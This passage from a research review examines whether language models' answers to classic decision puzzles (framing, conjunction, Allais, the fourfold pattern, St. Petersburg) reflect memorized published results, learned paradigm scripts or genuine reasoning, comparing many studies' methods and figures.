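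The Linda problem was one of 97 famous puzzles that Malek and colleagues simplified in this way. For 64 of the puzzles, they also wrote a version that kept the simplified logic but changed the setting and wording, so that it no longer resembled the famous puzzle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original puzzle | Simplified, familiar wording | Simplified, new wording |
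|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better with the new wording, as we would expect if the familiar text triggered memorized solutions. But the researchers selected puzzles in a way that exaggerates the difference. Puzzle writers had instructions to check that large models still failed each simplified puzzle, and to try again if the models solved it. o1 or a Gemini Flash model wrote each reworded version, and the researchers kept it only if the same model could solve it. Both steps favored puzzles that models failed in the familiar wording and solved in the new one. For o3, the remaining difference is 5 points, or about three puzzles.

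These results don't show whether the gap has closed on conjunction problems. The newest models in the table date from spring 2025, and their scores combine all 64 puzzles. The only evidence about reasoning models on conjunction problems is 40 runs on the café problem and the one reply from o1. None of these studies tested a reasoning model on both the original Linda problem and a set of closely matched new ones, so they don't measure its contamination gap.

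## Evidence from the Asian disease problem and other framing tests

Models that recall these problems from training should look rational on the Linda problem but human-like on the Asian disease problem. We therefore expect contamination to produce a larger framing effect on the Asian disease problem than on new framing problems.

Early tests couldn't check this because they used only disease stories like the famous one. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave three chatbots a disease problem in both wordings, and all three chose a different program depending on the wording. When the researchers retested Google's Bard in August 2023, its choice no longer changed. Bard may have become better at reasoning, or Google may have corrected its answer to this one problem.

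People still show the framing effect. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes the disease problem with a scale from 1 (strongly favor the sure program) to 6 (strongly favor the gamble). The average was 2.85 under the gain wording, a mild preference for the sure program, and 3.84 under the loss wording, just past the middle of the scale. A later wave of the survey gave almost the same result.

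Two framing tests, unlike the disease problem, don't offer a choice between a sure option and a gamble, so we can't use their results to predict how models will answer that problem. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, a model reads a percentage in positive or negative terms, such as a 90% success rate or a 10% failure rate, and then gives a rating on a seven-point scale. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied high-stakes advice from seven models. Restating a probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases, mostly to or from an uncertain answer.

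### Telling a model which experiment it is in

Bose tested old and new content, each with prompts that named the experiment and prompts that didn't. The framing test used gpt-oss-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI. The textbook scenario was the disease outbreak, and the invented one was a logistics failure with the same structure. Some prompts also gave the model a one-sentence persona, either warm and cooperative or skeptical and "comfortable disagreeing with others". The table shows the framing effect in percentage points, calculated from two shares of about 160 runs each.

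| Scenario | Experiment named | No persona | Cooperative persona | Skeptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Invented | No | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Textbook | Yes | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Invented | Yes | 79 | 54 | −46 |

When the prompt neither named the experiment nor assigned a persona, the model almost always chose the sure option under both wordings. When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the sure option in 99.4 percent of runs under the gain wording of the textbook scenario, but in only 37.5 percent under the loss wording.

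These results are evidence against recall of the published figures for two reasons. First, the effect was only 2 points without the name, even though the text of the textbook scenario should be enough to trigger a memorized answer. Second, the effect was 17 points larger on a story that nobody had published results for. If the name helped the model retrieve the published result, it should have helped most on the story that result came from.

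A paradigm script fits much better. A model that has learned that people in framing experiments play safe with gains and gamble with losses can apply this to an outbreak or a lost shipment, as long as it can identify the prompt as a framing experiment. Bose suggests that the script may have a stronger effect on new content, where no memorized answer competes with it. That is possible, but the logistics story may simply make gambling on a loss more attractive, and nobody has tested that story on people. Evaluation awareness could also produce this pattern, because the name identifies the prompt as an experiment.

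The near-zero effects are hard to interpret because a model that takes the sure option almost every time leaves little room for an effect to appear. With the skeptical persona, the unnamed model chose the sure option only about half the time under each wording, which left plenty of room. The effect was still only 4 points on the textbook scenario, with a margin of error of about 11 points, and on the invented scenario it went in the opposite direction from people's. So the lack of room probably isn't the whole explanation, although a persona that tends to disagree may have suppressed the effect.

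Naming an experiment doesn't make the model show every famous bias. Bose also tested the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue a project because they have already spent money on it. The effect never exceeded 2 points in either direction, with or without the name, but the prompts said that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which makes the right choice rather obvious. The name also made little difference to anchoring. The irrelevant number didn't affect the model's estimates on general-knowledge questions, but on questions about invented quantities the model gave almost exactly that number. Using it may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information.

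The framing result comes from a single-author preprint and rests on one model and one pair of stories. Other models may not respond to the name in the same way. Bose tested three models on a conformity experiment in which people often go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. When the models were given no persona, naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity on the textbook version from 0 to 83 percent but made almost no difference to two Llama models.

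### Six models that answer with one letter

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found far larger effects without naming the experiment. Their four stories involve an outbreak affecting 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund, a storm threatening 600 pieces of city equipment and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. In each, the sure option saves a third of what is at risk, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success is 1 in 3 in the outbreak and storm stories, and uncertain, between 10% and 50%, in the other two.

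Each story appeared in both wordings, and each prompt ran 30 times in a fresh conversation. In some runs, the model could first choose up to four of seven cards with more information about the options, such as their cost and worst case. The table shows how often each model took the sure option without any cards, and the framing effects without cards and with up to four. (Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the effects before rounding.)

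| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Effect, no cards | Effect, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |

All six models showed the human pattern when they had no cards, each with an effect larger than the 22-point average across human studies of similar problems. Four of the effects were also larger than the 50 points found in the original study.

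The cards reduced the effect in most models, but this doesn't show that better-informed models are less sensitive to wording. Most of the added information counted against the gamble, so it may have pushed models toward the sure option. The prompts with cards also had a different format.

Chandramouli and Gernand also wrote two paraphrases of each story's original gain or loss wording. Without cards, a model's framing effect varied by 7 to 50 points across these versions, depending on the model. For some models, rewriting a sentence or two changed the effect as much as one might hope to detect by changing the whole story. A researcher who compares one old text with one new one could easily mistake this variation for contamination.

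They also gave 198 students the same stories and cards. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 19 percentage points more often in stories worded as gains than in stories worded as losses. However, the students read two stories worded as gains and then the other two worded as losses, so the difference could have come from the stories or their order.

### Is the disease story different?

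The published results by story cover only the runs with cards. Each effect below is the share choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the share choosing it under the loss wording. Nearly every share is based on 90 runs.

| Model | Outbreak | Storm | Wildfire | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 40 | 42 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
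| Qwen3 235B | 16 | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 47 | 31 | 12 |

The storm problem is the best comparison for the outbreak problem because it has the same numbers and the same 1-in-3 chance. The framing effect was larger on the outbreak problem than on the storm problem by 26 points for GPT-4.1 (margin of error about 9 points) and 30 points for GPT-4o (about 11 points). For the other four models, the difference was between −1 and 13 points and could be due to chance.

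The two large differences are what we would expect if GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had learned the typical human answers to the disease problem. But the outbreak is also the only scenario that puts people at risk, and its loss wording says that 400 people "will die". The introduction says only that the outbreak will "affect" 600 people, and the gain wording doesn't mention deaths, so the two versions are not fully equivalent. A story about passengers on a sinking ferry, with matching descriptions of survival and death, would help to separate memory of the famous story from a reaction to deaths.

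Without cards, we can still work out whether the outbreak could be responsible for the whole effect. Each story contributes a quarter of the average. Suppose GPT-4.1 had shown the largest possible effect on the outbreak, 100 points. To reach the overall average of 62, the other three stories would still have to average

$$\frac{4 \times 62 - 100}{3} \approx 49 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation gives at least 21 points for GPT-4o and at least 46 for GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick. For Gemini, the minimum is only about 2 points, which is too low to show whether the effect was substantial. At least five of the six models therefore showed a substantial effect on stories other than the famous one.

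That doesn't rule out memory, because all four stories keep the original problem's 600 and its split into 200 and 400. A model could recognize the disease problem from these numbers even in a story about municipal equipment. Chandramouli and Gernand say they could not test whether any model had seen their exact scenarios. They also didn't ask the models which experiment the stories came from, which might have shown whether the storm story was recognizable.

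### A shift that the choices don't show

A model's responses to the old and new versions can differ greatly without the difference showing in its choices. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option and selects the most probable one. They ran each wording of the original framing problem and of one edited version 500 times.

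Jev chose the gamble in 15 runs, all under the loss wording of the original problem, and the sure option in every other run. Its choices therefore show a framing effect of 3 points on the original and none on the edited version. The loss wording raised the average probability of choosing the gamble by 34 points on the original problem, as one would expect from people, but lowered it by 11 points on the edited version. The contamination gap is therefore 3 points based on the choices and 45 points based on the probabilities.

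Jev answered the original version of a conjunction problem correctly in all 500 runs and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. This result and the framing result both match what recall should produce, since Jev looks more rational on the famous conjunction problem and more human on the famous framing problem.

The evidence is still limited because each comparison uses only one edited version. Imperatrice and colleagues then gave Jev 30 conjunction tasks. It broke the conjunction rule in 54 percent of responses, and the rate varied widely between formulations. The edited conjunction task that Jev always got wrong was therefore unusually hard. The edited framing problem may also be unusual, and only a larger set of new stories could show whether the effect usually reverses.

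### Near-zero and very large effects

Bose found an effect of 2 points when the prompt didn't name the experiment, while Chandramouli and Gernand found effects of 27 to 79 points. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they tested different models, but the cause of such different results is worth investigating.

One possible reason for the difference is the wording of the prompts. When Bose didn't name the experiment, the prompt described the task as routine and avoided psychological vocabulary. Chandramouli and Gernand told each model, "You are a participant in a decision-making study." That sentence doesn't mention framing, but together with 600 people and a 1-in-3 chance, it could be enough for a model to recognize the experiment. Their effects are closer to those Bose found after naming the experiment. Removing the sentence would be an easy way to test this explanation.

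The models also differed in whether they reasoned before answering. gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, while Chandramouli and Gernand asked for a single letter and turned off Gemini's thinking step. A model that answers immediately may follow the associations of words like "saved" and "die", while one that reasons first may calculate that the options are equal on average and choose the sure one under both wordings. That would give a framing effect near zero even if the model did not recognize that the two wordings describe the same outcomes.

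Always selecting the most probable option, as Jev does, can distort a framing effect, just as a temperature of zero can. Chandramouli and Gernand used a temperature of 1, at which a model's choices follow its probabilities. Differences in these settings can therefore partly explain why one study finds a near-zero effect and another finds a large one.

To find out which of these differences matters, researchers could run gpt-oss-120B on Chandramouli and Gernand's prompts, and their six models on Bose's.

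### What "insensitive to framing" can mean

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), a study of 20 models, seems to support the idea that reasoning removes the framing effect, although it used a different kind of test. It reported that conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, while reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were not. Chandramouli and Gernand cite this result to explain why they tested only models that answer directly.

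Ge and colleagues used three pairs of bare gambles. One offered a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500, and its loss version put the word "lose" before the same amounts. This changes the outcomes themselves, unlike in the Asian disease problem, where saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome.

Their measure of consistency reflects this difference. If $p_{\text{gain}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the shares choosing the gamble in the two versions, then for a single pair the measure is

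$$1 - \left|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\right|.$$

A model gets the full score of 1 if it reverses its choice between the versions. The table shows this score for three simple ways of choosing, along with the framing effect as calculated for the disease problem.

| Way of choosing | Gain version | Loss version | Consistency score | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure option | Sure 3,500 | Sure loss of 3,500 | 0 | 0 |
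| Usual human pattern | Sure 3,500 | Gamble | 1 | 100 |
| Best average result | Gamble | Sure loss of 3,500 | 1 | −100 |

A model that always picks the safe option would show no framing effect on the disease problem, but it gets the worst possible consistency score in Ge and colleagues' test, while the usual human pattern gets the best. So when they call reasoning models insensitive to framing, they mean that these models reversed their choices when gains became losses. A likely reason is that the reasoning models chose much like an agent that always picks the option with the best average result. The correlation with that agent's choices was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models.

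This shows that reasoning models calculate well when a calculation settles the choice. A calculation can't settle the disease problem, because both programs save 200 people on average, so it is still an open question whether a reasoning model would choose the same program under both wordings.

The gambles were also less new than they appear. Ge and colleagues say they wrote gambles similar to the classic ones, but not copies, to reduce the risk of memorization. One of their pairs is a 33% chance of 100 against a 34% chance of 96, which is Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400 with both payments divided by 25. Changing the amounts makes verbatim recall less likely, but a model trained on text about the original could still associate the probabilities with it.

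One of their comparisons bears on where such behavior comes from. They tested conversational and reasoning-trained versions of several openly available models, and the reasoning version usually came much closer to the best average result. In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, for example, a simple formula for choosing between the gambles fit the mathematics-trained version's choices almost perfectly, but fit the conversational version's much less well. Later training can evidently change how a model chooses between gambles a great deal, whatever its earlier training data included about the classic experiments.

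### Does original wording exclude contamination?

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) used problems that differed much more from the classic texts. Five models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode) chose among three options in new stories about sport, careers, business and international conflict. In every story, the first option offered a certain gain of half a point, the second a 50% chance of 1 point, and the third a 25% chance of 2 points, so the average gain was the same for all three.

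Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest, then subtracted the average score under the gain version from the average under the loss version. A positive result means models took more risk under the loss version, as people usually do.

| Story | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Championship game | 1.40 to 1.84 |
| Border dispute | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | 0.23 to 0.44 |
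| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to 0.45 |
| Trade route | −0.36 to 0.08 |
| Business merger | −0.24 to 0.12 |
| Change of career | −0.60 to −0.37 |

Payne argues that the models didn't simply memorize a rule such as "gamble more when losing", because that rule would have produced similar effects in every story. This is a reasonable argument against a rule that a model applies everywhere. The career-change story supports it best, because all five models took less risk in the loss version. The argument is weaker against a rule that a model applies only when a story resembles the classic experiments.

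Many of these effects may also have little to do with framing, because the gain and loss versions often describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship story, the game is tied with two minutes left, and the safe option guarantees a half-point lead, which is presumably enough to win. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the safe option only keeps the deficit from growing by another half point. A coach who wants to win has good reason to play safe in the first case and take the biggest risk in the second. When GPT-4o chose the riskiest option, its explanation was similar.

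The career story has a similar problem. One version describes an industry with widespread layoffs, and the other a chance to advance in a growing field. Taking a guaranteed job is a sensible response to layoffs. Since the situations differ, the effect could come from ordinary knowledge about sport and careers, without any memory of framing experiments or any inconsistency.

Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation. The loss version now started below a reference point and the gain version started at it. The models said they were indifferent between the options in 396 of 400 runs, and Payne concludes that framing effects come from the language of the stories. But the prompt defined the value of a change as equal to its size and asked for the action with the highest average value. The three options are exactly equal by that standard, so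 indifference was the only correct answer, even for someone who likes risk.

When Payne instead required a single choice, both models took the certain option in all 399 valid responses. Here too, they may have tended to choose the certain option when both options had the same expected value. The same tendency could produce the near-zero effects on the disease problem, where the two programs also have the same expected value.

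The results on these stories don't support the idea that reasoning removes the human pattern. On the championship story, o3 scored 1.64, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.68 with its thinking mode and 1.80 without it. However, the two versions of that story aren't equivalent, so even a model that reasoned well might show a large difference.

Giving a problem new wording therefore rules out verbatim recall of an answer, as long as the text really is new, but a model can still follow a paradigm script. In Payne's transcript of one run of the mathematical version, which has no story, o3 called the formula in the prompt the "prospect-theory" value function. It apparently recognized the theory from the prompt's heading, "Reference point problem", and its notation. o3 still declared itself indifferent in that run, so recognizing the theory did not make it produce the human pattern.

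Payne didn't test the canonical disease problem alongside the new stories, so the contamination gap can't be calculated. No human participants answered the new stories either, so it is unclear whether a reversal like the one in the career story occurs only in models. With both comparisons, researchers could tell whether the models had learned how people respond to such situations or only what framing experiments usually find.

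## Evidence from the Allais problem and other gambles

A model that has memorized how most people answer the Allais problem should switch from the sure payment to the gamble more often with the canonical numbers than with new ones. Hardly any studies test this, since most use only published gambles or only new ones. The size of the contamination gap on this problem is therefore unknown, and the evidence about memory is indirect.

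### Conflicting results on published gambles

*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024) tested GPT-4 on two pairs of choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. One was the common-consequence pair with payments of $2,400 and $2,500 that Binz and Schulz had given to GPT-3. The other was a common-ratio pair, in which the second choice divides both winning probabilities in the first by four. The first choice is between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and the second is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. In the original study, 80% of people took the sure $3,000, but only 35% took the 25% chance of $3,000.

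GPT-4 didn't reverse its preference on either pair. It calculated the average winnings of each gamble and always chose the gamble with the higher average, even when the averages were as close as $2,409 and $2,400. Choosing this way is enough to satisfy expected utility theory. All four replies that Nobandegani and colleagues print begin "To make a rational decision", so GPT-4 may have treated the questions as a test of rationality rather than a matter of taste.

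Ge and colleagues found that leading reasoning models also choose much like an agent that maximizes average winnings, so newer models may avoid the Allais reversal for the same reason. A more informative test would use a pair of choices in which both options have the same average winnings, so that maximizing the average doesn't favor either option. For example, the first choice could be between a sure €350,000 and a gamble with a 20% chance of €420,000, a 76% chance of €350,000 and a 4% chance of nothing. Removing the shared 76% chance of €350,000 gives the second choice, between a 24% chance of €350,000 and a 20% chance of €420,000.

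GPT-4 did behave like people on the Ellsberg problem, where the odds are partly unknown. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The first choice is between winning $100 on red and winning $100 on yellow. The second adds black to both options, which shouldn't change anyone's preference. Most people pick red in the first choice and "yellow or black" in the second, because those options have known odds, and GPT-4 did the same. Its explanation of the second choice wrongly treated a certain 60 winning balls as a higher chance of winning than an unknown number between 30 and 90. GPT-4 may have reproduced the answer from its training data and improvised the explanation, but ordinary caution about unknown odds could also produce this response.

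Nobandegani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have seen these problems in training. They recommend writing unpublished versions, showing that people reverse their preferences on them, and only then testing models.

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* gave the Allais problem to an older model, text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. The model violated expected utility theory, but in the opposite direction from people. Because the problem has only two choices, this means the model gambled when a sure payment was available and chose the safer option when it wasn't. A model recalling the typical human answers would not choose this way.

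### Why the two choices belong together

A researcher who asks each Allais choice in separate sessions learns only how often respondents picked the safe option in each. Call the safe option A and the risky one B. The difference between the two shares is

$$P(A_1) - P(A_2) = P(A_1 \text{ and } B_2) - P(B_1 \text{ and } A_2).$$

The first term on the right is the share of respondents showing the Allais pattern, and the second is the share switching the other way. If half switch in each direction, the difference is zero even though everyone has violated expected utility theory.

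A difference above zero is also ambiguous. Suppose 60 percent choose A the first time and 40 percent choose it the second time. Both rows below fit those figures.

| | A both times | A, then B | B, then A | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest violations | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Most violations | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

This matters most when a study pools several models, personas or stories, because choices may switch in different directions across them. With a single model and a single prompt for each choice, separate runs do show whether the model's probability of choosing A has changed.

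Averages can also show an apparent inconsistency where preferences never changed. Imagine a model that follows expected utility theory but makes random errors, more often when the options are close in value. A common way to describe this is

$$P(\text{safe option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the safe option's advantage in utility, measured against the typical size of the errors. In the common-ratio pair, dividing the winning probabilities by four also divides $d$ by four. If $d$ is 2.8 in the first choice, the model takes the safe option 94 percent of the time. In the second choice $d$ is 0.7, and the figure falls to 67 percent. That 27-point drop looks like a certainty effect, but the model preferred the safe option both times.

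Twenty-seven points is also the largest drop that errors of this kind can produce when the probabilities fall by a factor of four, so these errors can't explain the 45-point drop in Kahneman and Tversky's study. In a common-consequence pair, $d$ is the same in both choices, so the errors should produce no drop unless one choice is more confusing than the other.

People are also inconsistent in ways that have little to do with the Allais problem. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested each participant against all the assumptions of expected utility theory. One of these is independence, which implies that an outcome shared by both options shouldn't affect the choice. For the vast majority of participants, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic requirements, such as ranking options consistently. Researchers should therefore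 ask a model the same question more than once, to see how often its answer varies, before attributing a switch to the Allais problem.

The simplest way to link the two choices is to ask both in one session, in random order and with unrelated questions between them. The researcher can then count how many sessions fall into each column of the table. However, a model that is given both choices may recognize the pair or make its second answer consistent with its first. Alternatively, the researcher can ask each choice in a separate session and fit one utility curve and one error rate to the answers from many pairs. If the fit improves when the formula gives sure payments a bonus, that is evidence of a certainty effect.

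Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in four areas (risk, time, sharing with others and food) and checked whether some utility function could explain its decisions. The model was largely consistent, and more so than the people in a parallel experiment. Budget decisions like these have no famous answer to recall. But the test doesn't check the independence axiom, so a model could pass it and still show the Allais pattern.

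Some inconsistencies show up only when the researcher compares a model's answers to different questions. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a forum post, compares the bet a model chooses with the bet it values more highly. Across four models, the two differed 48.4 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. Psychologists documented the same reversal in people in the 1970s, so the models' training data could have included descriptions of it as well.

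### The certainty effect before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, used hundreds of generated prompts to test whether tuning strengthens the certainty effect. They started from three templates and varied how the options were presented, for example by giving either probabilities or percentages. They also put the options in every order and drew prizes between $2,400 and $5,000. They kept the prizes and probabilities close to those in the original research, and the example they print uses exactly the same ones as Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio pair.

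The control set had 336 prompts in which both options were risky, and the treatment set had 504 in which one option was certain. The bias score is the share choosing the certain option in the treatment set minus the share choosing its risky counterpart in the control set. The table gives the scores in percentage points.

| Family | Base model | Tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 24 (text-davinci-002), 67 (text-davinci-003) |
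| T5 | 9 | 17 (Flan-T5) |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 29 (Mistral-Instruct) |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base model, although the difference between T5 and Flan-T5 was not statistically reliable. When the prompt included one unrelated example, GPT-4, whose base model is not public, scored 20 and text-davinci-003 scored 43.

Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. They let the tuned models write an answer, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, because base models often generated more questions instead of answers. A low score for a base model could therefore mean that it hadn't understood the task. When the prompt included a few unrelated questions with answers to show the format, the Mistral base model's score rose from 3 to 31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores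 stayed low. For Mistral at least, tuning may have revealed a tendency that the base model already had.

The scores are also differences between averages. If all the pairs resemble the printed example, random errors alone could produce a score of up to 27 points, which could explain the results for text-davinci-002, Flan-T5 and GPT-4, but not the 67 points for text-davinci-003.

The base and tuned versions of Mistral had the same pretraining text, so descriptions of the certainty effect in that text were not enough to produce the effect in every setting. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the tuning data may contain similar questions with answers, but they did not search for them. Itzhak's later study with Belinkov and Stanovsky found that pretraining shaped biases more than the choice of instruction data did. The two results are compatible, since tuning could bring out a bias that comes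 mostly from pretraining.

Itzhak and colleagues list contamination as a possible limitation, even though they used new wording and numbers. Their scores combine prompts that use the published numbers with prompts that use new ones, but comparing the two groups would give a rough contamination gap. Indirect evidence comes from text-davinci-003, which showed the strongest human-like effect here but went against the human pattern on the Allais problem. If it had simply learned that people favor certainty, it should have shown the human pattern both times.

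### The fourfold pattern

Prospect theory also predicts how people value single gambles. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone considers exactly as good. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, compared GPT-4o's certainty equivalents with the human medians for gambles from a 1992 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Four of them show what psychologists call the fourfold pattern:

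| Gamble | Average result | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $5 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $95 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$5 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$95 |

People overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones. They will pay more than the expected loss to avoid an unlikely loss, but when a loss is likely, they would rather gamble than accept a certain loss equal to the expected one. GPT-4o valued nearly every gamble that involved only gains or only losses at its expected value, although the human figures had been in print for over thirty years.

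Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked similar questions in a different format, offering models 56 gambles, each with seven sure amounts to accept or reject. A model qualified only if its answers within a session were consistent, meaning that it didn't reject one sure amount and then accept a worse one. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo qualified. Neither distorted probabilities for gains, but for losses GPT-4 Turbo distorted them more than people do.

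Ross and colleagues gave the gamble's average result in the prompt, just before the list of sure amounts. This makes the results for gains less impressive, because a model could value a gamble "rationally" by copying that number. The qualifying test also removed the least consistent models. It can't detect recall, because a model that had memorized the original results could answer just as consistently. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original studies, but they say memorization is "something that we cannot rule out".

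### Boxes of money without risk

The economist Ryan Oprea found the fourfold pattern in a task with no risk. He showed people 100 closed boxes, some containing $25 and the rest nothing. They would receive the contents of one random box in the "lottery" condition and the average of all the boxes in the "mirror" condition. With 10 full boxes, for example, the mirror pays $2.50 for certain. People still overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, and they showed the matching pattern for losses. Oprea concludes that the pattern comes from the difficulty of the calculation and not from attitudes to risk. Critics reply that his participants may have mistaken the mirrors for ordinary lotteries.

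Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran a larger version of Oprea's experiment with language models. They raised the amount to $50 and used 19 probabilities from 5% to 95%, compared with Oprea's four. They also told some models that they were "very bad at math", "average at math" or "a mathematical genius". Five models answered every combination ten times, giving 15,200 responses.

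Lotteries and mirrors produced similar results throughout. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, the less capable models, departed strongly from the average result at low and high probabilities. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the average result, but they clearly showed the fourfold pattern when told they were very bad at math.

Horton and colleagues argue that recall is an unlikely explanation, because Oprea's paper became widely known only in 2024, the mirror condition was new, and most of the probabilities in their own tests don't appear in it. They also reject the possibility that the models had read decades of research on lotteries and were giving the standard response. The response changed with the assigned mathematical ability, and they found no well-established link between mathematical ability and the fourfold pattern that a model could have learned. They do note some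 evidence that people with lower cognitive ability are slightly more risk-averse with gains. They favor the explanation that the models learned how people handle complicated problems from many ordinary examples.

The argument works well against verbatim recall of Oprea's results but is weaker against a paradigm script, because textbooks describe the fourfold pattern as a general rule. A model that has learned the rule can apply it to any amount or probability, and also to mirrors, which are described much like lotteries. Its training data need not include the claim that people who are bad at math show the pattern. Accounts of prospect theory contrast the calculated value of a gamble with ordinary people's answers. If a prompt instructs a model to be bad at calculation, the obvious alternative is to give the answers those accounts attribute to ordinary people.

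Random guessing could also contribute. Horton and colleagues dismiss noise because it should sometimes have reversed the pattern and never did, but guesses about a bounded amount err mostly in one direction when the correct answer is near a bound. A 5% chance of $50 is worth $2.50 on average, so a guess between $0 and $50 will usually be too high, while the same guess for a 95% chance will usually be too low. If a model guesses at random in one run out of ten and calculates correctly otherwise, its average answers will be $4.75 and $45.25 instead of $2.50 and $47.50. The same thing happens with losses, so guessing produces all four parts of the pattern. A model told that it is bad at math may well guess more often.

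Guesses in one run out of ten would barely change the median, so reporting medians alongside the averages would help separate guessing from a systematic tendency. To test for a script, researchers could remove the boxes and ask for the average value of 100 crates of fruit, of which 5 are worth $50 and the rest nothing. If a "very bad at math" model still overvalued the crates, a learned rule about gambles would be a less likely explanation. Horton and colleagues did a similar check for another experiment in the same paper, on whether people find price increases fair. They translated the story into ten languages and had GPT-4 write new versions, and the main pattern persisted. They do not report rewriting the boxes problem in this way.

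### Paying to play a coin game

A model can match people on a famous gamble and stop matching them when the rules change. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until the first heads and wins $2 if it comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average payout is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots,$$

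which is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them named a finite amount, and the median was $10.

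At least 13 of the 28 models offered $10 or less for the original game, which looks like human behavior. But when Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the average payout to $21, all but 2 models offered $21. The limit only removes the largest prizes, so nobody should pay more for the shorter game, yet at least 11 models offered more for it.

Huang and colleagues made three other changes. The "human-like" responses in the table are the ones they expected from earlier research on people.

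| Change | Human-like response | Models responding that way (of 28, temperature 0.7) | Most common other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 plays with a budget of $10,000 | Offer more per play, but less than $100 | Not reported separately | 13 models offered the full $100 |
| Wealth of $100 or $10,000 | Offer somewhat more when richer | 5 | 13 models offered nearly everything they had |
| Job as a produce sorter, nurse or IT manager | Offer more in better-paid jobs | 6 | 22 models responded weakly or inconsistently |

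One possible explanation is that the models remember the famous game and the modest sums people offer for it, but have to calculate when the rules change. Huang and colleagues didn't test for memorization, and they say their experiments can't identify the cause. Another possible explanation is that the models took their bids from the prompt, which included the examples "(e.g., 10, 20, 100, etc.)" with its request for a specific number of dollars. An infinite average gives a model no usable number, and the median bids, $10 at the higher temperature and $20 at a temperature of zero, match the first two examples. Running the original game again without the examples would test this. The $21 bids can't have come from the examples, so the models probably calculated those.

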